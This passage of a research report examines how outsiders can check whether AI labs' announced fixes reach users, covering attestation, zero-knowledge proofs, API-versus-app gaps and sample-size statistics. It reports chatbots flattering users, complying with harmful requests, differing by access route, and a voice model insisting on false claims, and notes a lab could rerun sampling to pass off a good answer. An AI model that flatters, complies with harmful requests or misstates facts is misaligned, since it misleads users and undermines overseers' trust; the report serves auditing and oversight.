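In tests, attestation slowed models modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With one request at a time, protection reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, the loss was 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured losses of 4 to 8% on H100s in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and these shrank as the workload grew.

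In more recent tests, *EnclaveX (2026)* found that the slowdown came from the chip's protected mode, which has to make extra copies of data moving in and out. Attestation itself did not slow the model down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX (2026)* found a fairly stable loss of output, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so a provider might also need spare capacity. These percentages may be too low for the labs' biggest models, which run across many chips that constantly exchange data.

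None of the nine companies in the scorecard offered a public way to verify what it was serving. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that the key-management systems needed to do this at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI. Apple had already announced a related system in 2024, Private Cloud Compute, which runs its larger AI models on attested servers. Apple said that it would record the servers' software in a public append-only log and that its devices would send requests only to servers running software in that log. It designed the system to protect privacy, but a similar one could show which version of a chatbot had answered.

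### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust any chip. The lab publishes h, the hash of its secret weights W. When it returns an answer y to a prompt x, it also sends a proof of this statement:

$$\exists W:\; H(W)=h \;\text{ and }\; f(W,x,s)=y$$

A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that weights with the published hash produce this answer to this prompt, given the random numbers the model used to choose its words. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. A lab that had used different weights would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The user has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, and still needs evidence that the published hash belongs to the version the lab tested.

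If the lab can choose the random numbers freely, it can run the model repeatedly until it gets a good answer, then prove that the model produced that answer. Every proof would be valid, but a tester would underestimate how often the model misbehaves. To prevent this, the tester should supply some of the randomness after the lab has committed to its own.

The main obstacle to these proofs is their computational overhead, which Cai and colleagues described in 2025 as substantial for large language models. They cited zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis still described the field as active research. None of the scorecard's nine companies provided such proofs.

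Spot checks would take much less computing than proving every answer. The lab would sign each answer when it sent it, and an auditor would later choose some at random and demand proofs. If a tenth of the answers came from a different version, 44 checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. At 15 minutes per proof, the checks would take 11 hours of computing for a model of zkLLM's size. Larger models would take longer, but a lab could perhaps manage this for an occasional audit.

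### When the fix is outside the weights

Even if outsiders could prove which weights are being served, they would miss many fixes. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. An outsider who believes the promise about the weights still can't tell from the model ID whether a fix to a classifier has shipped.

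The table shows what an attestation report would need to cover for fixes in different parts of a system.

| Where the fix is | Example | Does the hash of the weights change? | What else the report must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Restoring the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 | Yes | Nothing more |
| System prompt | Removing "match the user's vibe" | No | The prompt and the code that inserts it |
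| Router | Sending distressed users to a reasoning model in September 2025 | No, but the answer comes with a different model's hash | The router's code and settings |
| Safety classifier | An update under an unchanged Claude model ID | No | The classifier and the answer as it leaves the classifier |
| Serving software | The image repair for GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Probably not | The serving software |

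For a system prompt, the protected software can include the prompt's hash in its signed report. A changed hash would prove that the lab had replaced the old prompt, but it wouldn't reveal the new instructions. If the lab also published the text, outsiders could read the change without extracting the hidden prompt. A zero-knowledge proof can similarly treat the prompt as a hidden input with a published hash. A log entry alone would show that the lab had written a new prompt, but not that the model ever received it.

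Routing is a little easier to check. If each model signs its own answers, a tester without access to the router can send a message that shows acute distress and see which model's hash comes back. This confirms the routing only for the messages the tester sent. To prove the general rule, the lab would have to attest the router too, or prove the router's computation.

It is harder to establish how much the parts outside the weights matter in practice. In *the name is not the model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the author sent 100 harmful requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through two services. Eleven AI graders judged its answers. At the median, they found harmful compliance with 57% of requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's own API. The author then compared two OpenRouter routes to the model that reported the same dated version. One route complied with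 25 requests that the other refused, and the reverse never happened. Compliance under that dated name also fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days, far more than chance would explain.

The post argues that a hash of the weights would have missed the part of the system that caused these differences. This is plausible, but the author could not inspect the system behind the API. The routes may have used different hidden prompts or run different weights under one label, and a hash would reveal the latter. The test covered one model through one router, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

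A lab could attest its whole configuration by publishing a separate hash for each part, which would be more useful than a single hash for everything. Judging by OpenAI's fingerprints, a single hash could change dozens of times in two months, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. With separate hashes, an outsider could see that the system prompt had changed on Sunday while the weights and classifier had not. Someone would still have to decide which changes require new safety tests, and Abraham and Bucknall propose thresholds for this.

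### A verified version can still behave badly

If OpenAI had attested every part of ChatGPT in April 2025, users could have proved that they were talking to exactly the GPT-4o that the company had tested and approved. The model would still have flattered them just as much, because none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Proof of which version is being served lets people reuse the results of a behavioral test. If a tester finds that 3.5% of a version's answers are harmful, and the hashes are the same six months later, the figure still applies to the same kinds of prompts. If a hash has changed, the tester has a reason to run the test again. But an outsider who keeps getting harmful answers from the live service can conclude that the problem isn't solved without knowing which version is being served.

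## Do API tests show what users of the consumer app get?

Most people who complain about a chatbot use its app or website, but most outsiders who test one use the API, which lets a program send prompts in bulk. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that of 113 sycophancy studies covered by an earlier review, 96% tested models mainly through APIs. Such tests can show that a fix reached ordinary users only if the model behaves much the same in the app or website as it does through the API.

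### Seven systems, two routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot websites with APIs for seven systems (two from ChatGPT, three from Claude and two from Gemini) in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to each system's website and to the closest matching API model, within seconds of each other, and repeated everything five times. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: six on general knowledge, math and reasoning, and three on social bias, expert facts and sycophancy.

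On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the website (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Two runs of the same prompt also agreed slightly more often through the API (96.9%) than on the website (94.8%). The gap between the API and the website can be as large as the gap between two models. GPT 5.4 Thinking's API and website scores differed by 4.6 points, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark through the API.

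Some gaps were much larger than the average. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. The gap was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the API did better in 40 of those 42.

The sycophancy benchmark had the largest average gap, 11.9 points, more than twice that of any other benchmark. Each item describes a personal conflict posted on Reddit, once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong counts as sycophantic, because its verdict depends on who is asking. The table shows how often each system did this over 100 conflicts. For the last column, the researchers added a publicly circulated version of the app's hidden system prompt to the API requests.

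| System | API | Website | API with circulated system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 56% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 33% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13% | 21% | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks slightly less sycophantic than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, but nearly twice as sycophantic on the website. Changes of order like this were common. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and by website score, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is partly because some systems' scores were close together. On a general knowledge test where every system scored between about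 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11, while on the expert facts, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. But the sycophancy scores were also fairly spread out, and their correlation was only 0.50.

Adding the circulated system prompts to API requests did not reliably recreate the app. It made API answers about as inconsistent as website answers, but across 45 comparisons the average gap between API and website scores stayed about as large as before. The table suggests this happened because the prompts affected models differently. The prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its website score, barely affected Sonnet, pushed Gemini past its website score, and moved Opus and GPT 5.3 Instant further from theirs. These prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could explain more of the gap.

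Changing sampling settings such as temperature made no significant difference in any of eight tests. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight. But the researchers tried these changes only on social bias and on a sentence-completion test, so the settings could still affect sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues could not verify that the website and the API were running the same version of a model, which they list as a central limitation. If the versions differed, part of the gap is a difference between models rather than between apps and APIs. This matters a great deal for explaining the gap but less for checking a fix, because API results are misleading either way. A second limitation is that the ChatGPT accounts were Enterprise accounts, which most ChatGPT users don't have.

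### The gap changes direction

The gap between app and API varies in size and direction across products, so a tester can't correct for it by a fixed amount. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using a larger sample from the same collection of Reddit conflicts. They measured four kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism and needless validation. With all four combined, the app was more sycophantic than the API for ChatGPT (82% against 64%), Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%), but less so for DeepSeek (61% against 68%).

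DeepSeek sided with both people in a conflict in 82% of cases through the API and 43% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest this may partly reflect Chinese norms of social harmony, but a difference in versions seems at least as likely. DeepSeek's July 31, 2026 update reached only the API, so any comparison after that date would have tested two different models.

The two studies also got different results for ChatGPT. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT 5.3 sided with both people 24 points more often in the app than through the API. Wang and colleagues found it did so 3 points less often in the app, which could be chance. The gap between the two results is too large to be sampling error. Klem and Peters made the model choose one of two verdicts, while Wang and colleagues also allowed for "everyone sucks here" in their scoring, which may have lowered their count of responses that sided with both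 people. The studies also used different accounts, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them. Both studies found that Claude and Gemini side with both people more often in the app.

For moderation, meaning refusing, filtering or softening an answer, the evidence is weaker than the paper that reports it suggests. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025, and concluded that the websites were consistently stricter than the APIs. But their judges agreed poorly:

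| Judge | Gemini pairs: website stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT pairs: website stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Chance alone could produce any of the splits in the first two rows. Claude Haiku's counts are far too lopsided to be chance, but it agreed with the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which scored each answer individually, marked 86% of ChatGPT's website answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, it marked 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers. ChatGPT's website may well be stricter than its API, but the study doesn't settle which is stricter for Gemini.

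The gap can also change over time. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that presents ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. In early November 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the website rose from 33 to 71 out of 100 within about two weeks, while its API rating stayed at 25. A newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the claim about 72 on the website in November. By February 2026 it answered zero there in 13 of 15 runs, but still gave 75 through the API. A tester checking then whether xAI had stopped Grok from endorsing the claim would have reached opposite conclusions, yes from the website and no from the API. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction, since they came without explanation and one answer gave first 40 and then zero.

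### When an API test gets the change backwards

A constant gap would do no harm in a before-and-after test, because it would cancel out. If g is the rate of a behavior in the app minus its rate through the API, then:

$$\Delta_{\text{app}}=\Delta_{\text{API}}+(g_{\text{after}}-g_{\text{before}})$$

Here Δ is the change in the rate on each surface. A tester who uses only the API assumes the term in parentheses is zero.

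API tests can be a poor guide to what users of the consumer app get, as one health study shows. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website three times to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, through ChatGPT and through the API.

| Share of answers that | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
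| Asked the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |
| Asked for information or offered to produce more | 71% | 98% | 99% | 67% |
| Stated a limit with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 42% | 25% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking asked patients for more information 23 percentage points more often than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, but 24 points less often in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.4 asks better follow-up questions before giving medical advice, an API test would have supported the claim even though ChatGPT users were getting fewer questions. The comparison exaggerates the effect of an ordinary update, because GPT-5.3 Instant answers quickly, while GPT-5.4 Thinking reasons at length and could search the web. But Kirgis and colleagues also saw the gap reverse between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

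The medical content varied much less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals in each answer that weren't in the patient's question, then measured the share of items two answers had in common. For GPT-5.3, the share was 62% when one answer came from the API and the other from the app, and 65% when both came from the same source. An API test is therefore probably more reliable for checking a fix to what a model knows or recommends than a fix to how it treats the user, which is what most announced behavioral fixes aim to change.

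### What comes between the model and the user

An API request usually bypasses the app's hidden system prompt, router and memories of earlier chats. Wang and colleagues turned memory off and started every prompt in a new chat, which made the comparison cleaner but less like how most people use a chatbot. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. A test with an empty account could not reproduce the alleged behavior.

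A chatbot's behavior can also depend on who the user is, as with ChatGPT's teen mode, and where they are. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 locations in 13 languages and found substantial geographic variation in moderation, so a tester in California can't assume that a fix works the same way in India.

Labs often release changes in stages. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced Health in ChatGPT, a version of the service for medical questions, but it didn't begin the broader US rollout until July 23. When Pu and colleagues selected Health by hand in August, it activated for 42 of their 50 questions. The other eight were about someone else's health. A fix to this feature might therefore not reach a parent asking about a sick child.

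A/B tests create a similar problem. Wang and colleagues rotated their prompts among several accounts and found no significant differences between the accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but if a lab were testing a fix on 5% of accounts, a tester with five accounts would have a 77% chance of not getting the fix on any of them.

Voice modes can run a different model. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT Voice told a user that its underlying model was GPT-6, then wrongly insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's. An OpenAI employee replied that Voice was running GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* explains that the voice model does this for web searches, deeper reasoning and more complex work. Testing GPT-6 through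 the API would reveal little about the answers that GPT-Live-1 gives by itself.

Until July 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode used a model from the GPT-4o era, according to Willison (2026). People who spoke to ChatGPT after the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant were therefore probably not using the improved model, though OpenAI could have changed the voice mode separately.

Even two people using the new voice mode may get different models. At launch, paying customers got GPT-Live-1 by default and free users got a smaller version, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026). GPT-Live-1 reached the API on September 10, two months after it reached the app, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Sunny K S's *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?* reports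 that two older voice modes also remain in ChatGPT's settings until December 11, 2026.

### How to test the app itself

The most controlled method is the one that Wang and colleagues used, and they have released their software. It works roughly as follows:

1. Open several new accounts with the same subscription and the same visible settings, and use them all from one network.
2. Turn off memory, personalization and tools such as web search.
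3. Start each run in a new browser profile, with no cookies or history, and log in by hand.
4. For each prompt, have every browser session open a new chat, select the model and enter the text, then wait. API requests for the same prompt wait too.
5. When all the sessions are ready, submit everything at once, so that an update can't fall between the two halves of a comparison.
6. Save the whole page, reduce both sets of answers to plain text and grade them in the same way.

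Testing through the app mainly requires subscriptions and time. The researchers sent at most 150 prompts every three hours to avoid burdening the providers or looking like a bot. At that rate, collecting 300 answers before a fix and 300 after would take six hours each time, which is slower than using an API but manageable.

Small technical faults can look like changes in behavior. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software had to enter the text another way. Pu and colleagues had to select GPT-5.4's answers in ChatGPT by hand because the copy button left out a short opening passage that users could see. Websites also change their layout and block automated browsers, and their terms may forbid automated access. Lipphardt and colleagues had to give up on automation and enter their 100 prompts by hand. Automated collection succeeded for Klem and Peters, whose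 own tool, SycoUI, collected about 36,000 answers from four websites.

Matched accounts and fresh sessions show what a new user with an empty history gets. To test what other users get, a tester can build personas, which are accounts with an invented age, background and history. Common Sense Media did this when its testers posed as young teenagers on adult accounts. The tester also needs to send the same prompts to a plain account to tell whether the persona made a difference. Personas take days or weeks to build, and each represents only one kind of user. The provider may also be unconvinced by the results, as Common Sense Media found.

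Volunteers can run the tester's prompts in accounts they already use, which have real histories that a tester would need months to fake. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., 2026), 15 people filled in psychological questionnaires and asked their usual chatbots to do the same. The researchers report correlations between users' answers and their chatbots' answers, but with 15 people and 56 traits, some of these would occur by chance. The method suits some prompts better than others. For example, a volunteer who pretends to be suicidal may set off safety features and leave a false record in the chatbot's memory, which could affect later conversations.

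Donated conversations come closest to what people experience. Users export their chat histories and give them to researchers, who can compare replies from before and after a fix. Only this method can still produce a baseline after the announcement, because the old replies already exist. But people rarely write the same thing twice, so a difference in replies may come from what users wrote and not from the model. Donors aren't typical users, they may leave out the conversations that matter most, and researchers have to protect very private material. Studying rare problems also requires a huge collection. Finding about a hundred messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania would take a million messages, or a thousand from each of a thousand people. Recruiting people who have had a crisis while using a chatbot would yield more, but researchers couldn't use their conversations to estimate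 how common the problem is.

### Matching the test to the fix

The right surface depends on where the lab made the change.

| What the lab changed | Where to test it | What an API test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The API for most of the prompts, and the app for a smaller sample of the same ones | Whether the app has the new version, and whether its other parts weaken the effect |
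| The app's system prompt or router | The app, on ordinary accounts | Probably the whole fix |
| A safety classifier | Every surface on which people reported the problem | Surfaces where the classifier is missing or set differently |
| Protections for teenagers | The app, on teen accounts and on adult accounts that act like teenagers' | The whole fix |
| Use of earlier conversations | The app, on accounts with real or constructed histories | The whole fix |
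| Voice mode | Voice mode itself, with spoken prompts, on free and paid accounts | Any difference between the voice model and the text model |
| The API only, as in DeepSeek's July update | The API | Nothing, but the result doesn't apply to the app |

For a change to the weights, the tester needs the smaller app sample both before and after the fix to estimate whether the gap between API and app results has changed. Twenty or thirty answers on each side would only sometimes reveal a reversal as large as the one in the health study, so the app sample needs to be larger than that.

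Labs often don't say where they made a change, so testers should start with the product and account type that the original complaints came from, and test the API at the same time for comparison. If the app and the API improve on the same day, the lab most likely changed the model's weights. If only the app improves, the lab probably changed its prompt, router or filters, or gave the app a newer model first. If only the API improves, the fix hasn't yet reached the app users who complained.

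## How many tests does it take to show that a behavior has declined?

The number of answers a tester needs to collect depends mostly on how common the behavior was before the fix. Suppose a lab says it has cut a behavior by 65%. If the behavior used to appear in 20% of answers, a tester needs about 105 answers from before the fix and 105 from after it to confirm the cut. If it used to appear in 0.2%, the tester needs about 12,500 from each period. Both numbers assume a carefully designed test. Without one, the difference between the two periods may come from a change in the prompts or grading instead of the chatbot, however many answers the tester collects.

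### A before-and-after test, step by step

Suppose a lab announces that its chatbot no longer approves when users stop taking their medication, one of the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025. A tester who had prepared in advance could check the claim like this:

1. Define the behavior so narrowly that two people will usually agree on whether an answer shows it. "Sycophancy" is too vague. "Approves of stopping a prescribed drug without suggesting a doctor" is close to usable.
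2. Write down the grading rule, the number of answers to collect and the main comparison before seeing any results, so as not to pick a lucky measure afterwards.
3. Collect a baseline from the old version, using many different prompts and several answers to each. Save every answer in full.
4. Run the whole baseline a second time. The gap between the two runs shows how much the results move when nothing has changed.
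5. After the fix, send the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts with the same settings. In both periods, also send them to a model that has not changed.
6. Remove the dates and model names, shuffle all the answers together and grade them in one batch.
7. For each prompt, subtract the share of bad answers before the fix from the share after it. Then average these differences over the prompts.

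Testers often skip the fourth step, although it is simple. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls it a null test. To measure how small a change in behavior a test can detect, the paper trained small open-weight models on harmful advice and ran every version twice. On questions about whether a model would grab extra resources, the two runs differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, which is the number expected from a 5% false alarm rate.

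Hiding the dates from graders matters because people who expect an improvement tend to see one. It doesn't work perfectly, since graders may recognize a new version by its style. The subtraction in the last step makes the test more precise, because prompts that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, and the difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing those scores question by question removes a third of the variance, so the tester needs a third fewer questions.

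### Adding an unchanged model

The unchanged model in step 5 is a control. If its answers also seem to improve, something other than the fix has changed, such as the grader or the way the tester's software submits prompts. The tester then subtracts the control's change from the chatbot's, a calculation called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example with 300 answers in each cell:

| Share of bad answers | Before | After | Change |
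|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the announced fix | 20% | 7% | −13 points |
| Unchanged model | 18% | 14% | −4 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −9 points |

Without the control, the tester would attribute a 13-point fall to the fix, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data) of 8 to 18 points. With the control, the estimate is 9 points and the interval is 1 to 17, which is wider because the calculation combines four uncertain numbers instead of two. To regain the original precision, the tester would need a little more than twice as many answers in each cell.

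The method assumes that whatever changed the control's results would have changed the chatbot's by the same amount. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer can't change, so any change in its results must come from the test itself. An older snapshot from the same lab can also reveal changes in shared parts of the service. But if the lab put the fix in a shared safety classifier, the older snapshot gets the fix too, and subtracting its improvement hides the effect the tester is looking for.

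Identical weights can give slightly different results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reran its unmodified model in every session, and the scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The paper therefore warns against treating differences of that size between servers as drift.

### Two published comparisons, recalculated

Reuters' two tests of Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts and then in 29 of 43. That is a fall from 81.8% to 67.4%, or 14 percentage points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

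$$\sqrt{\frac{0.818\times 0.182}{55}+\frac{0.674\times 0.326}{43}}\approx 0.088$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 32. The two-sided p-value is about 0.10, so the two batches do not establish a change. They don't rule out a substantial improvement either, because the interval includes a fall of 30 points. To detect a true fall from 82% to 67% four times out of five, Reuters would have needed about 140 attempts in each batch.

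Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every attempt as independent. The Irish Examiner describes a reporter who asked Grok for a picture of a shy colleague in a bikini, and then for a more humiliating pose. Grok complied both times, and continued to comply after the reporter wrote that the man was crying. If Reuters counted these as separate attempts, they provide less information than requests in separate conversations would. Calculations on the totals also can't correct for any differences between the two batches of prompts.

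CCDH tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same 120 prompts and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. If the two sets of answers had come from unrelated prompts, the p-value would be 0.16. Because the prompts were the same, the right method is a paired test, usually McNemar's. It uses only the prompts on which one model gave a harmful answer and the other a safe one, and checks whether those disagreements split more unevenly than would be expected from coin tosses.

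GPT-5 must have done worse on 11 more prompts than GPT-4o did, since 63 − 52 = 11. But the total number of disagreements could be anywhere from 11 to 115, and the conclusion depends on it:

| Prompts on which only GPT-5 was harmful | Prompts on which only GPT-4o was harmful | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 63 | 52 | 0.35 |

Quinn gives only the totals, which are consistent with every row of the table. All the examples in Futurism, including a request for advice on hiding an eating disorder, are prompts that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered. A journalist looking for striking examples would choose those, so they don't show how often the reverse happened. CCDH could settle the question by publishing how many prompts only GPT-5 answered and how many only GPT-4o answered.

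### The cost of rarity

For independent answers, the number a tester needs in each period is approximately:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ is the rate before the fix and p₂ the rate after it. The constant 7.85 comes from choosing a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The table applies the formula to a 65% cut from different starting rates.

| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed in each period | Bad answers expected, before and after |
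|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 105 | 21 and 7 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1,230 | 25 and 9 |
| 0.2% | 0.07% | 12,500 | 25 and 9 |
| 0.0052% | 0.0018% | 480,000 | 25 and 9 |

As the last column shows, a tester has to see about 25 bad answers in the baseline before a drop to 9 is convincing, so rarer behaviors take more tests. The bottom row uses a real rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found 5.2 answers per 100,000 that broke OpenAI's mental health rules in a sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. At that rate, an outsider sampling ordinary conversations would need nearly half a million from before the fix and as many from after it to confirm a 65% cut.

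The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items a comparison needs and corrects the p-values when testers compare many models or topics at once.

Adding answers to a small sample until the result becomes significant raises the false alarm rate, because every extra look is another chance for a fluke. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common industry practice, rerunning a standard test at the 5% level as each new result arrived, and got a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. A tester can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance. Li instead uses a method that works like betting against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, someone who starts with $1 and places fair bets has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the balance after every answer and report a change if it reaches $20.

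If a tester finds no bad answers after a fix, the true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the "rule of three": with no failures in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% after 300 clean answers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each of those 700 people received one relevant reply a week, a 1% failure rate would mean seven bad replies a week.

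The rule needs a fairly large number of tests, but the same reasoning works for small samples. When CNN asked ChatGPT once after the GPT-4o rollback whether the reporter was a god, the sensible answer ruled out only failure rates above 95%. Common Sense Media received no alerts from more than a dozen new teen accounts, which is compatible with alerts reaching up to about a fifth of such parents. A result with no failures shows a decline only if there were failures in the baseline.

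Labs can estimate how often a very rare behavior occurs from relatively few samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer based on how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

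In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a bad answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. This helps predict a worst case, but someone checking a fix would still need forecasts for the model before and after the fix that are precise enough to compare.

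### Why repeats are not independent evidence

A tester who sends each of ten prompts 100 times gets 1,000 answers but covers only ten situations. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 a few Wikipedia pages 100 times each, it always refused one and never refused another, so most of those answers added almost no information.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same prompts reduces only prediction noise. That is enough if the tester's claim is only about those ten prompts, but a lab's claim is usually about a behavior in general, so the choice of prompts matters too.

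Miller's formula for the number of questions includes both:

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest change the tester wants to detect, ω² measures how much the true change varies between questions, and σ² measures how much answers to the same question vary. K is the number of answers collected per question, and A and B stand for the two versions. Raising K shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change ω². In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers per question would lower it only to about 6.6.

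Rewording a prompt doesn't create an independent one either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* asked 30 questions in six wordings each and counted the 180 prompts as 30 pieces of evidence. Miller found that treating related questions as independent made the margin of error on one reading test a third of what it should have been. The test's 9,622 questions were about only 588 passages and provided about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions.

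Repeats are still worth collecting when each failure is rare. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A prompt that looks fixed after one answer may only have become less likely to fail. Harmless rewording could also change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

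The number of questions also limits how small a change a test can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used 30 questions, and the smallest shift it could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always behaved well and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. For its 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. When the paper finds no change, it reports how large a change the test could have missed.

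### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody wants to read 25,000 answers, so testers usually have a language model grade them. Suppose it catches a share s of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the true rate is p, the measured rate m is:

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The tester estimates s and f by having people grade a sample of the same answers. These estimates are uncertain, and in one of the paper's examples it took about 200 human-graded answers to narrow the final interval to 10 points.

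A fairly good grader might catch 90% of bad answers and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If the true rate falls from 10% to 3.5%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to 8.0%, so a 65% cut looks like a 41% cut. If the true rate falls from 0.2% to 0.07%, the measured rate only falls from 5.17% to 5.06%, because nearly everything the grader flags is a false alarm. Detecting that difference would take more than 600,000 answers in each period instead of 12,500. Having a person reread the roughly 650 flagged answers in each set of 12,500 is far cheaper.

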